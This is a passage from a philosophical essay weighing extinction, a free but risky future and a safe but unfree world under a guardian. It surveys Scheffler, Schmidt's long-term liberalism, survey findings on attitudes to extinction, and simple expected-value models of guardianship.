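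Scheffler thinks that many people would still lose motivation. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might see little reason to go on if the cure would take fifty years to find. The same could happen to people who build libraries or campaign for better government. He expects this to affect even activities that don't obviously depend on the future, though surely people would go on relieving pain and enjoying one another's company.

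If he is right, the existence of future people matters for the sake of people alive now. Kaczmarek and Beard, whom Fanciullo discusses, extend a similar idea to the dead. They argue that letting humanity end would wrong people in the past who made grave sacrifices for later generations, because it would make those sacrifices pointless.

However, cancer researchers keep working even though anyone who thinks about it knows that humanity will end eventually. Projects seem to need successors for decades or centuries, not for as long as the Sun can support life. The successors must also suit the project. A historian who hopes that future readers will argue with her book gains little if a guardian has locked it away, while an engineer's flood barrier protects people whether or not they are free.

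### Adding other values to welfare

Many people probably care about both future welfare and achievements or past sacrifices. Fanciullo's objection to giving humanity a value beyond its members' welfare also applies to valuing achievements and sacrifices, since people who defend these goods must say how many slightly bad lives a great age of science could make up for.

They might answer that achievement and misery can't be weighed exactly against each other. It seems impossible to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. They are not exactly equal either, since one more good paper would then have made Einstein the greater. Parfit calls such things imprecisely equal. Similarly, a future with magnificent science and slightly more misery than happiness might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good.

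Fanciullo replies that this only moves the problem, since nobody has a principled way to say where such a future becomes plainly worse than extinction. He concedes that the additional values may still exist. The lack of a principled cut-off seems fairly ordinary. A government has no formula for dividing money between hospitals and museums, but nobody concludes from this that museums are worthless.

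Fanciullo's objection does not apply to everything Scheffler says about the future, because it excludes reasons that come from people's attachments. These are the kind of reasons that the infertility case brings out most clearly.

### Whether the future will be good

Anyone who values survival for the lives and achievements that follow from it needs to know what will follow. Parfit wrote late in life that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", but Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will".

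Much of Mogensen's doubt concerns animals. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people think such chickens' lives are not worth living, although the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree. Humans also displace wild animals. If those animals have good lives, displacing them is a loss to weigh against human happiness, but if their lives are mostly hunger and fear, it could be a gain. One could claim that the best human lives contain goods, such as scientific understanding, that no number of mildly bad lives can outweigh. That may be true, but the claim favors humans, which could bias us toward accepting it.

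Ordinary people's judgments about extinction also depend on how good they expect the future to be. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment of Parfit's that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, but expected most people to disagree. The study replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes that killed 80% or 100% of people, to make recovery from the smaller one more plausible.

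They asked participants to rank the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. Anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of those answering the second question who found extinction uniquely bad:

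| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A very long and very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

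The sterility version resembles Scheffler's infertility case. If 80% of people become sterile, there will still be successors to carry on today's projects, but there will be none if everyone does. Yet fewer than half of the participants in either country thought the step from 80% to total sterility was the greater one, and the American sample's answers did not differ statistically significantly from those to the plain question. Participants may have been thinking about the billions who would want children and could not have them. People's answers on a questionnaire are also a poor guide to how they would feel while living through the outcome.

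In the utopian version, the future had no war, crime or depression, and people were much happier than they are today. This version raised the British figure by 53 percentage points over the plain question, but the reminder alone raised it by 27. The other 26 points might not be due entirely to the quality of life. The utopian version also stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and it made humanity's recovery certain if 80% died, whereas the reminder only left recovery open.

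The experiments don't show that people value survival only if the future is good. Someone who thinks humanity is worth preserving in all circumstances can also think it worse to lose a marvellous future than a mediocre one. To tell these views apart, researchers would have to describe a bad future, or a comfortable but unfree one, and ask whether extinction would still be a loss, but they didn't do this in any of the five versions.

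In a separate survey of 183 Americans in the same paper, about 78% said that extinction would be bad, although on average they expected the future to be only about as good as the present. This suggests that people can think extinction would be bad without expecting a utopia. Those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse. Schubert (2019), in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, suggests that such lay judgments are relatively unstable, since a reminder alone changed so many of them.

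More recent surveys have not varied the quality of the future in this way. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% and 66% of two American samples, and 70% of a Chinese sample, thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. From a list of possible reasons, Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first is close to Parfit's ideal goods.

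People can think extinction is bad without considering it a pressing concern. Americans in the same research ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social issues, behind law and order but ahead of transport. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

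### If other beings took our place

Suppose people live out their lives in comfort, have no children and leave the Earth to machines that are happier, cleverer and kinder than they were. If humanity's survival is only a means, its extinction should be no loss as long as the machines achieve the ends that survival served.

Machines with good lives would provide the additional lives that the Argument from Additional Lives values, so Shiller thinks humanity should let them replace it if their lives would be much better. Bostrom and Ord define humanity so broadly that they need not count this as its end. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) hoped for "descendants or successors" and thought that future humans or "supra-humans" might achieve great goods that we cannot yet imagine.

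Mogensen describes a stricter view, on which what matters is perhaps the values that govern the future, and we should accept even very strange successors "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". This might include machines that developed through a long argument with human beings about how to live, but it would exclude machines that seized power, even if they were just as happy.

If machines outlived humanity, only some of today's projects would continue. A machine could extend a mathematician's proof, but it would have no use for a cure for cancer. Nobody would be left to inherit a family farm or say the prayers parents taught their children.

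Bernard Williams thought humans were entitled to care about their own kind without first proving that humanity deserved it. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never be better until humans are gone. Williams thought the proper response to a human who agreed with the aliens would be to ask which side that person was on.

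Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, so loyalty can't excuse everything. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to give her own a better life. Similarly, partiality toward humanity could justify people in refusing to be replaced by machines without giving them any right to mistreat the machines. It also gives people reason to mourn the loss of humanity, whether or not the universe is worse for it.

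## Survival as a means to individual freedom

Only individual people, not humanity as a whole, can feel pain, fall in love or go to prison, and many liberals conclude that only individual people have claims on one another. Anyone who starts from this premise and wants to justify taking away someone's liberty to save humanity has to say which people would benefit, and how. If survival is a means to freedom, the answer is that more people would get to live freely.

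### Claims belong to persons

If survival matters only as a means to individual freedom, there may be little to say against extinction. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, hurt or kill existing people, and traumatise them. She judges these reasons by contractualism, roughly the theory that people should act on principles they could justify to each person, and finds that only the harms to existing people count.

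Beard and Kaczmarek reply that nothing in such a theory stops possible people from having a claim to exist. That would be a strange claim, because if people failed to honour it, there would be nobody they had wronged. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people in the distant future already have some rights as "expected persons". This explains how there could be a right not to inherit a poisoned planet, since that right protects someone who will probably be born, but it is much harder to derive a right to be born from it.

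In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, the political philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2023) applies a similar individualism to freedom, arguing that how free a society is depends only on how free its members are. His main reason is that freedom is valuable for individuals, who use it to pursue what they care about. He also cites Isaiah Berlin's warning that a switch from individual to collective freedom can excuse restricting people in the name of their "real freedom". Anyone who counts group freedom separately must also decide which groups matter, since a person may belong to a social class, a church and the set of people who share her surname. On Schmidt's view, the ability to settle other planets would make humanity freer only if it gave individual people more options.

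G. A. Cohen gave a well-known counterexample in which ten people are in a locked room. Any one of them can pick up a key and leave, but the door will open only once. Nobody leaves. Each person is free to go, yet the group seems unfree. Schmidt argues that the prisoners dominate one another, because each could shut the others in for ever by leaving, and they could do nothing about it afterwards. This explanation doesn't require the group to have a freedom of its own.

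If any skilled biologist could release a deadly virus, the free world would be a little like that room, because everyone's freedom would depend on the restraint of strangers. An individualist can therefore support controls on dangerous technology for the sake of liberty. But the people subject to those controls must be able to limit the power of those who impose them, and in the guarded world they can't.

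### Long-term liberalism

In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the government's climate legislation because it left too much of the work of cutting emissions to later years, and so failed to protect freedom over time. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, uses this case to introduce what he calls long-term liberalism. It is the view that freedom should be a central goal of laws, policies and social norms, and that we should often be especially concerned with how much freedom people will have in the long run. (PhilPeople, a database of philosophers' work, lists a version published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2025.)

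Schmidt uses "freedom" to mean option-freedom, and he counts a person as free to do something only if she is actually able to do it. Poverty and illness can therefore make people less free, just as the police can. He assumes that one can measure a person's overall freedom by the number and quality of her options.

Having options can be valuable apart from the particular ones a person takes. The philosopher Ian Carter compares freedom with money. People want money to buy particular things, such as a bar of chocolate, but also because they don't know what they will want later. Freedom is valuable for a similar reason, since people change more than they expect to and often need to try out careers or partners before settling on one. They also learn from other people's experiments in living. And they need to be able to refuse things, because a person with only one possible course of action hardly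 has a choice.

These reasons apply to all future generations. Someone born in the year 3000 will also change her mind and learn from her neighbours. Some of the reasons grow stronger with time, since a social experiment that requires sacrifices can benefit every later generation. People today also know less about what their distant descendants will want than about what their children will want, so they have more reason to let those descendants choose for themselves.

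Schmidt then gives two arguments for paying special attention to the long run. One, the Scale Argument, is that the future could contain an enormous number of people. He cites estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that range from 10^14 people to 10^45 in scenarios with artificial persons or space settlement. A small change in the prospects of so many people could outweigh a large change for those now alive. People today could make the future freer, for instance by preventing a dictator from using AI to entrench a regime that outlasts him. They could also make it longer, mainly by preventing extinction.

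Schmidt thinks other liberals have mostly overlooked extinction as a threat to freedom. He mentions one exception. *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) counts extinction as the worst case for anyone who wants to keep future people's options open, because then "there are no options at all for future generations". This is true, but there would also be no one who lacked options. A person who never exists isn't made worse off by a lack of options, as a prisoner is.

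Tonn also uses the obligation to maintain options, along with obligations of fairness and of finishing humanity's business, to calculate how much extinction risk is acceptable. The results are all at or below 10^-20, or one in a hundred quintillion. For comparison, Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Nobody knows how to reduce the risk to Tonn's standard, and a government that seriously tried might have to eliminate many of the options it was supposed to maintain.

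The Level Argument is that future people might be much freer than anyone is now. Incomes and abilities have grown enormously since industrialisation. Automation could free people from unwanted work, medicine could give them more healthy years, and societies that only recently loosened their rules about gender and sex may loosen them further. Schmidt accepts that freedom could also stagnate or collapse. If that can happen, the argument gives people as much reason to steer towards a free future as to ensure that humanity survives.

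It matters here whether extra freedom keeps its value once people have plenty. Some theorists think too much choice makes people worse off. Schmidt answers that the experiments behind this claim are weak, often fail to replicate, and provide little evidence about whole lives or societies. If he is wrong, a guardian that offered a decent range of jobs, partners and hobbies might provide most of the freedom worth having.

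Schmidt also addresses longtermists, who think that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individual actions. But people who design institutions to last for centuries can't predict what will happen and may be wrong about what is good. A fundamentalist theocracy has a tiny chance of being the best form of government, but it would be terrible according to many moral views. A free society is safer because it has something good about it according to many different moral views, and because later generations can correct its mistakes.

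This is a serious objection to the guarded world, where nobody could correct a mistake in the guardian's design. But extinction is even harder to correct. The argument favours a free world that survives over both the guarded world and extinction, but it doesn't show which of those two is worse.

### Making people free and making free people

Philosophers call freedom's value telic if the right response is to promote freedom, by producing as much of it as possible, and deontic if the right response is to respect it, by not taking it away. Suppose a government could get a hundred political prisoners released abroad by jailing one innocent critic at home. Someone who wants to promote freedom has a reason to make the deal, while someone who wants to respect it has a reason to refuse, because the critic is a person with purposes of her own and it would be wrong to use her like this.

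In *Freedom's values*, Intropi (2022) applies the second kind of reason even to a deadly option. An artist, Mildred, puts a lethal electric fence around some quicksand as an art installation. Noah can no longer walk into the quicksand, which would have killed him. He had no right to go there, and Mildred isn't trying to protect him from himself. Intropi still thinks she had some reason not to take the option away, though other reasons could easily outweigh it. Before the fence went up, Noah could make a difference as an agent by refusing to walk into the quicksand, but now his refusal makes none.

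None of this applies unless Noah exists. Schmidt likewise treats duties of respect as duties towards persons, including future ones. He assumes that respect gives people a reason not to create someone who would have very little freedom, but no reason to create someone who would have a lot. Adapting Narveson's slogan about happiness, he asks whether the duty to "make people free" implies a duty to "make free people". It doesn't seem to, just as the duty to keep promises doesn't imply a duty to make them.

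Respect still rules out most of the ways people might cause extinction, since killing everyone would deprive billions of people of all their freedom. But this reason applies to any massacre, and the absence of later generations does not strengthen it. Schmidt gives a further, fairly weak reason of respect, which is that people might go through a period of severe unfreedom before the end. This reason would not apply in Scheffler's infertility scenario if the last people lived out their lives in comfort and liberty.

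Lock-in differs from extinction because the subjects of a permanent tyranny would exist, and each would have a complaint. Someone who cares only about respecting freedom should therefore fear such a tyranny more than a peaceful extinction. A liberal has a strong reason to prevent extinction only if they want to promote freedom and also think that adding free people makes the world better. Schmidt assumes this for most of his argument but doesn't try to prove it.

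### Scoring two futures

Even people who want to promote freedom can disagree about how to add it up. Imagine we can measure freedom from 0 to 10. In a short, free future, 10 billion people live before humanity dies out. Eight billion of them are at level 9, and the other two billion are very poor and at level 3. In a long, guarded future, 40 billion people live, all at level 4.

| Rule | Short, free future | Long, guarded future | Better future |
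|---|---|---|---|
| Total freedom, in billions of units | 78 | 160 | Guarded |
| Average freedom | 7.8 | 4 | Free |
| Level of the least free person | 3 | 4 | Guarded |
| Number of people below a minimum of 5 | 2 billion | 40 billion | Free |

The last verdict depends heavily on where the minimum is set. If it were 3.5 instead of 5, nobody in the guarded future would fall below it, but two billion people in the free future still would. The table also treats both futures as certain, so it doesn't show what risk of extinction would make them equally good.

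Schmidt prefers a rule that gives extra weight to gains for people who have little freedom. In a fixed population, this favours the poor over the privileged, but when population size varies, it also favours large populations whose members each have little freedom. If we take the square root of each person's level of freedom before adding, for example, the free future scores about 27 and the guarded one 80, so the guarded future's lead grows from roughly two to one to almost three to one. With enough extra people, the guarded future would score higher even if each of them had hardly any freedom, much as a large enough population living on muzak and potatoes can outrank a smaller, better-off one in Parfit's example.

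One way to avoid this, which Schmidt discusses, is to set a range of levels that count as neutral. Adding someone above the range makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse. If the range starts above 4, every life in the guarded future counts against it, and as far as freedom goes, it would be better for those people never to exist. (Schmidt describes adding someone within the range as leaving the world equally good, which runs into the problem with exact neutrality again.)

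Extinction today would create no additional freedom, so the total rule ranks it below both futures. The average rule gives it no score, since there is nobody to average over. But if the goal is to have as few people as possible below the minimum, extinction gets a perfect score, because that number would be zero.

Schmidt says that long-term liberalism is "surprisingly robust" across different rules. That seems right for making the future freer, which is good under almost any of them. He also argues that people who care about average or peak freedom can support preventing extinction, because later generations might reach very high levels of freedom. In the guarded world, they would never reach those levels, so the rules differ most on the choice between extinction and permanent guardianship.

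### Would future freedom swamp present freedom?

If trillions of future people could be free, the freedom of the few billion now alive looks small by comparison. A government could censor its critics and read everyone's mail, and claim that it was protecting the freedom of future people. Schmidt calls this the Swamping Objection. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reports a similar worry, that the stakes of extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian government.

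Schmidt doesn't welcome that conclusion. In a 2022 UKrant interview, *Andreas Schmidt takes the long view*, he doubts that authoritarian systems are the answer to long-term problems, although he thinks whether democracies can deal with them is a real question. In *The Freedom of Future People*, he notes that longtermists can give the distant future less weight or accept limits on what anyone may do for its sake. He also thinks some sacrifices are reasonable, such as restricting emissions now to protect people's freedom later. His main reply, though, is that present and future freedom usually go together.

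Schmidt uses the term "General Convergence" for the claim that trying to make people free in the long run typically gives us strong reasons to protect freedom now. One reason is that institutions tend to persist, so a dictatorship is unlikely to be the best route to a free future. Schmidt mocks the promise of a few repressive years followed by "free communist heaven". Freedom and unfreedom can also reinforce themselves. Open debate helps people improve their institutions, while an economy that enriches a small elite gives that elite the means to capture politics and enrich itself further. In the worst case, a regime uses new technology to make its power permanent.

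This is plausible about ordinary politics, although there are exceptions such as South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after decades of authoritarian rule. A bigger difficulty is that free institutions last only as long as the people who live under them. If liberty made it easier for someone to release a plague that killed everyone, liberty would end too, despite its tendency to persist. Schmidt recognises that General Convergence might fail for catastrophic risks, so he makes a separate claim about them.

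Risk Convergence is the claim that most measures to reduce catastrophic risk are likely to preserve or increase freedom in the near term as well. The first argument for it is empirical. Catastrophes take away freedom, as the COVID-19 pandemic did through lockdowns, poverty and early deaths. Such catastrophes could happen soon, and governments can do something about them at a reasonable cost.

The weak step in the argument concerns cost. Schmidt relies on work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risk passes the cost-benefit tests used in American policy even if only near-term benefits count. But a measure that costs little money can still greatly restrict freedom. Reading everyone's messages, for example, might cost very little, but it would restrict freedom far more than stockpiling vaccines, which barely restricts it.

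Ord's estimate gives a rough idea of how much liberty people now alive could give up and still benefit overall. A measure that removed his entire one-in-six risk would save them at most about a sixth of the freedom they could otherwise expect. If it also took away a quarter of their freedom, they would be worse off on balance. Their descendants might still gain if the same danger would otherwise return every century. The Swamping Objection is about this kind of case, in which the interests of present and future people don't converge.

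Schmidt's second argument borrows from Scheffler. If many of today's projects would lose their point without future generations, then making humanity's survival more likely makes those projects more valuable. Better options mean more freedom, so reducing the risk of extinction makes people freer now. Schmidt admits that the argument fails once the risk is so low that reducing it further would not improve anyone's options. The argument also depends on measuring freedom partly by the quality of options. With such a measure, a guardian could replace many mediocre options with a few excellent ones and claim to have made people freer.

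The third argument comes from Maria Paola Ferretti, who thinks exposing people to a risk reduces their freedom even if nothing goes wrong. Schmidt imagines that his partner decides to play Russian roulette with him in his sleep at some point this year. He can still make plans, but he is less likely to be able to carry them out, so he has less overall freedom. By the same reasoning, reducing the risk of a global catastrophe always makes people freer, other things being equal.

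Other things aren't equal if we reduce the risk by putting everyone under surveillance. The possibility that a guardian might one day turn on its subjects would also make their plans insecure. They could be fairly confident that it won't and still be at its mercy. Schmidt's definition of liberal freedom doesn't count being at a guardian's mercy as a loss in itself, but his account of Cohen's prisoners does.

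Risk Convergence is probably true as a claim about most measures. The guarded world could be an exception, since it would greatly increase safety but greatly restrict freedom. Someone who wants to reject the guarded world even if it would produce more freedom in total needs a different reason, such as respect for the people it would rule.

### Is freedom the end, or one more means?

Freedom may itself be a means to something else. Friedman (2013), in *FREEDOM HAS NO INTRINSIC VALUE*, argues that when people choose deliberately, they use their freedom as a means to what they hope to achieve, and so treat it as if it were not an end in itself. But people can want freedom both as a means and as an end, just as someone who asks a friend for a lift to the airport can also value the friendship for its own sake.

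Schmidt's own arguments create a more serious problem. He relies on freedom's instrumental value, which he thinks is probably most of its value. He says that even where freedom seems valuable for its own sake, this is often because it is part of something else, such as autonomy. If freedom matters mainly because it helps people live well, then survival is a means to freedom, which is itself a means to good lives. The view starts to look like the Argument from Additional Lives, with the added claim that free people tend to have better lives.

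If freedom doesn't make outcomes intrinsically better, it gives no separate reason to create free people and, as Schmidt notes, needs no population theory of its own. The scores in the table would then be rough estimates of something else, probably well-being, and the guarded world might score higher if that were measured directly.

Schmidt could answer that nobody is able to measure or supply well-being directly. Freedom, like money, is useful to people because no one else knows exactly what they will want. He also cites studies in which freer societies have greater well-being and life satisfaction, though he doesn't claim that they settle the matter. This is a good argument against any human government that offers to manage its citizens' lives, but it would be much weaker against a guardian that knew what its subjects wanted and could provide it. A liberal who relies on freedom's usefulness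 is betting that there will never be such a guardian, or that it would not stay reliable for a million years.

Freedom may also have a value that no guardian could provide by other means. *The Symbolic Value of Freedom* (Intropi, 2025) discusses T. M. Scanlon's example of the freedom to choose whom to marry. In a society where people are expected to choose their own spouse, a woman whose parents choose for her has lost something, even if they pick the man she would have picked herself. A guardian that arranged perfect marriages would still deprive its subjects of this value. A chosen marriage may be better than an arranged one, but it doesn't follow that there should be more marriages, or more people to get married.

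In *Freedom's values*, Intropi considers the view that it is good that beings capable of agency exist, whether or not this is good for anyone. If so, people would have a more direct reason to prevent extinction, one that doesn't depend on well-being. But the existence of agents would then be good for its own sake, even without freedom. The subjects of the guarded world would still be agents, so there would be some reason to preserve them even if they were never free. Machines that could set their own ends would be agents too, and this reason wouldn't favour human beings over them.

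## Ranking extinction, a free but risky future and a safe but unfree one

Anyone choosing between liberty and safety has to rank three outcomes: early extinction, a free future that might end in extinction at any time, and a safe but unfree future under a guardian. The table gives the ranking that follows from each of the four positions if nothing else is at stake. The last position has two rows because someone who cares about happy lives and someone who cares about great achievements may disagree about the guardian.

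| Survival is valuable as | Order, from best to worst | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|
| An unconditional end | Guarded, free, extinction | A strong enough reason of another kind, such as people's rights, could put the free future first |
| An end only while people are free | Free, then guarded and extinction level | A looser condition, such as flourishing, could put the guarded future ahead of extinction |
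| A means to freedom | Free, then guarded and extinction level | If freedom means having options, the guarded future has some, and over a long enough time it could have the most |
| A means to happy lives | Guarded, free, extinction | If the guardian made its subjects miserable, the guarded future would come last |
| A means to science, art and justice | Free, guarded, extinction | If most of the achievements could continue under a guardian, the guarded future could come first |

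Nobody here prefers extinction to the free future, but people disagree about whether the free future is better than the safe one and whether the safe one is better than extinction. A grandmother might think it much better for her descendants to live safe but unfree than never to exist, and still vote for the free future because she thinks the danger is small.

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to decide her vote, because the free future is a gamble. She also has to say how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose she values free survival at 1, guarded survival at 0.7 and extinction at 0. If the futures would otherwise be equally long, she should take the gamble only when the chance of surviving in freedom is above 70%.

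### Free centuries and guarded centuries

A guarded future would probably last longer than a free one, and a simple model can account for this. Suppose that a free century is worth 1, a guarded century is worth *g*, and the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century within each future. Humanity then survives for an average of 1/*r* centuries, just as it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get a six. If the risk under freedom is 1% per century, the free future lasts 100 centuries on average and is worth 100. If the risk under guardianship is 0.1%, the guarded future lasts 1,000 centuries on average and is worth 1,000*g*. The guarded future is therefore worth more when *g* is greater than 0.1.

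The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* credits this kind of model to Ord and Adamczewski. The philosopher David Thorstad uses it in *High risk, low reward*, but doesn't count the century in which humanity goes extinct. This gives 99 and 999 expected centuries and hardly changes the threshold.

The threshold is low. Someone who thinks that losing liberty destroys four-fifths of a century's value must still prefer the guarded world, by 200 to 100. But the threshold is the guarded world's risk divided by the free world's, so it depends on how much safer the guardian makes people. If the guardian only halved the risk, a guarded century would have to be worth more than half as much as a free one.

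People who hold different positions will choose different values of *g*:

- If *g* is 1, a century counts for the same whether or not people are free. This suits someone who values survival unconditionally and values nothing else, or someone who cares only about happiness and expects the guardian to supply as much of it as freedom would. The guarded world wins by ten to one.
- If *g* is 0, guarded centuries add nothing. This suits someone who values humanity only while it is free, or who values survival as a means to non-domination. The guarded world is then worth the same as extinction, however long it lasts.
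- If *g* is below 0, the guarded world is worse than extinction, and making it safer makes it worse still. At −0.1, a thousand guarded centuries come to −100.

Giving the unfree future a negative value requires a claim from outside the four positions, such as that the subjects' lives are bad or that their existence under a guardian is an injustice. A lack of freedom is not enough by itself because, as Schmidt points out, most measures of individual freedom don't go below zero. Even a prisoner in solitary confinement cannot have fewer than zero options. To get a negative number, one has to set a minimum level of freedom and count anyone below it as a loss.

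The model also assumes that every free century is worth the same, which is doubtful if humanity is making progress. Thorstad considers a version in which value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. The free world then scores 9,900. If the guarded world progressed at the same rate, it would score 999,000*g*, and guardianship would be better even with a *g* of only about 0.01. But if the guardian kept its subjects safe by freezing their way of life, the guarded world would score only 999*g*, and *g* would have to be nearly 10 for guardianship to be better. For anyone who cares about science or moral progress, whether a guarded world can keep developing matters far more than how pleasant it is at first.

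One may also doubt that any guardian could keep humanity so safe for so long. A thousand centuries is roughly twenty times as long as states have existed. Even at a risk of 0.1% per century, a world has only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. The *Summary* of Thorstad's work on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk makes a similar point about much longer periods. People would have to bring the risk down to about one in a million per century to add even one in a hundred million to humanity's chance of lasting until the Earth becomes less habitable. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall, in which case people would give up their liberty and also be less safe.

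### Guardianship for one dangerous century

Few people propose permanent guardianship, but a guardian that protects humanity through a dangerous period and then steps down is more tempting. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century in freedom and a 99% chance under a guardian, but if it survives under the guardian, there is a chance *p* that liberty never returns. If a free future after the dangerous century is worth 1, an unfree future *u*, and extinction 0, then staying free is worth 0.90 and accepting the guardian is worth 0.99 × (1 − *p* + *pu*).

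If an unfree future is worth nothing, guardianship is the better choice only when 0.99 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 0.90, so *p* must be below about 9%. If an unfree future is worth half as much as a free one, the limit doubles to about 18%.

| Value of a permanently unfree future | Guardianship wins if the chance of losing liberty for good is below |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.2% |
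| 0.75 | 36.4% |
| 1 | Any chance is acceptable |

These values are for whole futures, including their length. If an unfree future lasts ten times as long as a free one, as in the earlier model, it is worth half as much when each guarded century is worth a twentieth of a free one. If each guarded century is worth a tenth of a free one, the two futures are equally good and there is no reason to mind if the guardian stays. Many people who say that permanent guardianship would be a disaster probably don't think this depends on whether guarded centuries are worth less than a tenth of free ones. They more likely reject the assumption that extra centuries can make up for lost liberty.

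The calculation leaves out the liberty that people would lose during the dangerous century. Including that loss makes little difference if a long and fairly safe future follows. For example, if the free future has an expected length of 100 centuries and the guarded one has no value, the limit on *p* falls from 9.1% to 8.1%.

A temporary guardian is much harder to justify if the danger persists. Thorstad shows that when risk stays constant, reducing it in a single century can never be worth more than one extra century of human existence, because humanity faces the same risk again in the next. If a free world faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last ten centuries. Cutting the risk to 1% for one century adds only nine-tenths of a century. For anyone who sets *g* at 0, that gain is not worth a century of freedom, even if liberty were certain to return. The case for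 a temporary guardian therefore needs what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He thinks there is little good evidence for it.

The other number that matters is *p*, the chance in the model that people who have already handed power to a single authority never get it back. In a post for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. That figure is under the 9% limit, but it isn't an estimate of *p*, because it includes the chance that such a regime arises at all, starting from a world of many states.

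Caplan's reasons for worrying suggest this chance could be much higher. Past totalitarian regimes lost wars, or became milder when new leaders replaced a dictator. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he argues that such regimes need reliable successors to last, but must expose potential successors to demoralising outside influences to keep up with freer rivals. A world guardian would have no rivals, and if it were a machine, it might not need successors either.

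*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of a truly perpetual regime much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting tyrannies would still end eventually. That is reassuring about perpetual rule, but less so about a guardian that stays for five hundred years. Unless people could build in a way to dismiss the guardian that it could not block, a *p* below 9% seems optimistic.

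### What the numbers leave out

Neither model includes rights. If imprisoning a harmless religious minority would slightly raise humanity's chance of survival, the only thing against it in either model is the value the prisoners lose, and a large enough future outweighs that loss. Anyone who wants to respect freedom as well as promote it will object to this.

A single value for a century also doesn't show how its goods are distributed. A world in which everyone is half free could have the same *g* as one in which half the population is fully free and enslaves the other half. If the guardians were human, they would presumably be freer than everyone else, and they might also decide what *g* is.

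Finally, nobody has measured these risks. If a guardian would raise the odds of survival from 90% to only 92%, and an unfree future is worth nothing, the limit on *p* falls to about 2%. It is just as easy to err in the other direction. *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020) uses 100 trillion future lives as an illustration, and with a figure like that, an error of one in a million in the odds changes the expected number of lives by 100 million. People who want power have an obvious motive to exaggerate both the danger and their ability to prevent it. The models can still show which beliefs a person would need to accept a guardian, but they aren't evidence for those beliefs.

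### Permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom and Ord group permanent tyranny with extinction because either could destroy most of what humanity might otherwise become. For Bostrom, the destruction has to be "permanent and drastic". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes this destruction as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could contain no humans, humans who can never rebuild civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". In an interview with Fitch, Ord gives the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime gains global power and people may never be able to escape it.

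Ord thinks a regime can count as permanent without lasting for millions of years. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he classifies a regime by humanity's prospects when it ends. If humanity is by then much more likely to collapse or die out than to fulfil its potential, the regime was an existential catastrophe. If all of humanity's chances are still open, it was only a "dark age". A thousand-year tyranny could therefore count as a dark age, even though some forty generations would have lived under it. Ord's category depends on what humanity can still become, so it indicates little about how much people suffer under the regime.

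Grouping the two outcomes together usefully stops planners from treating a world dictatorship as a success so long as everyone survives. In the dangerous century, staying free carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, while accepting a guardian carries a 1% risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, a chance *p* of permanent unfreedom. The two total risks are equal when *p* is about 9%, which is also the break-even point if an unfree future is worth nothing. A planner who aims only to minimise existential risk, and who counts permanent unfreedom as a case of it, therefore assigns an unfree future zero value without arguing for it.

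It is debatable whether the guarded world is a dystopia, since its subjects are fed, housed and fairly content. Pablo (2023) notes in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum that a dystopia is defined by the value it lacks, so a world may be a dystopia according to some moral theories and not others. A utilitarian could consider a billion contented subjects a modest success. Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody living in them wants, those that only some people want and force on the rest, and those that most or all of their inhabitants want. A guarded world with willing subjects would be in the last group, and its inhabitants would deny that anything had gone wrong.

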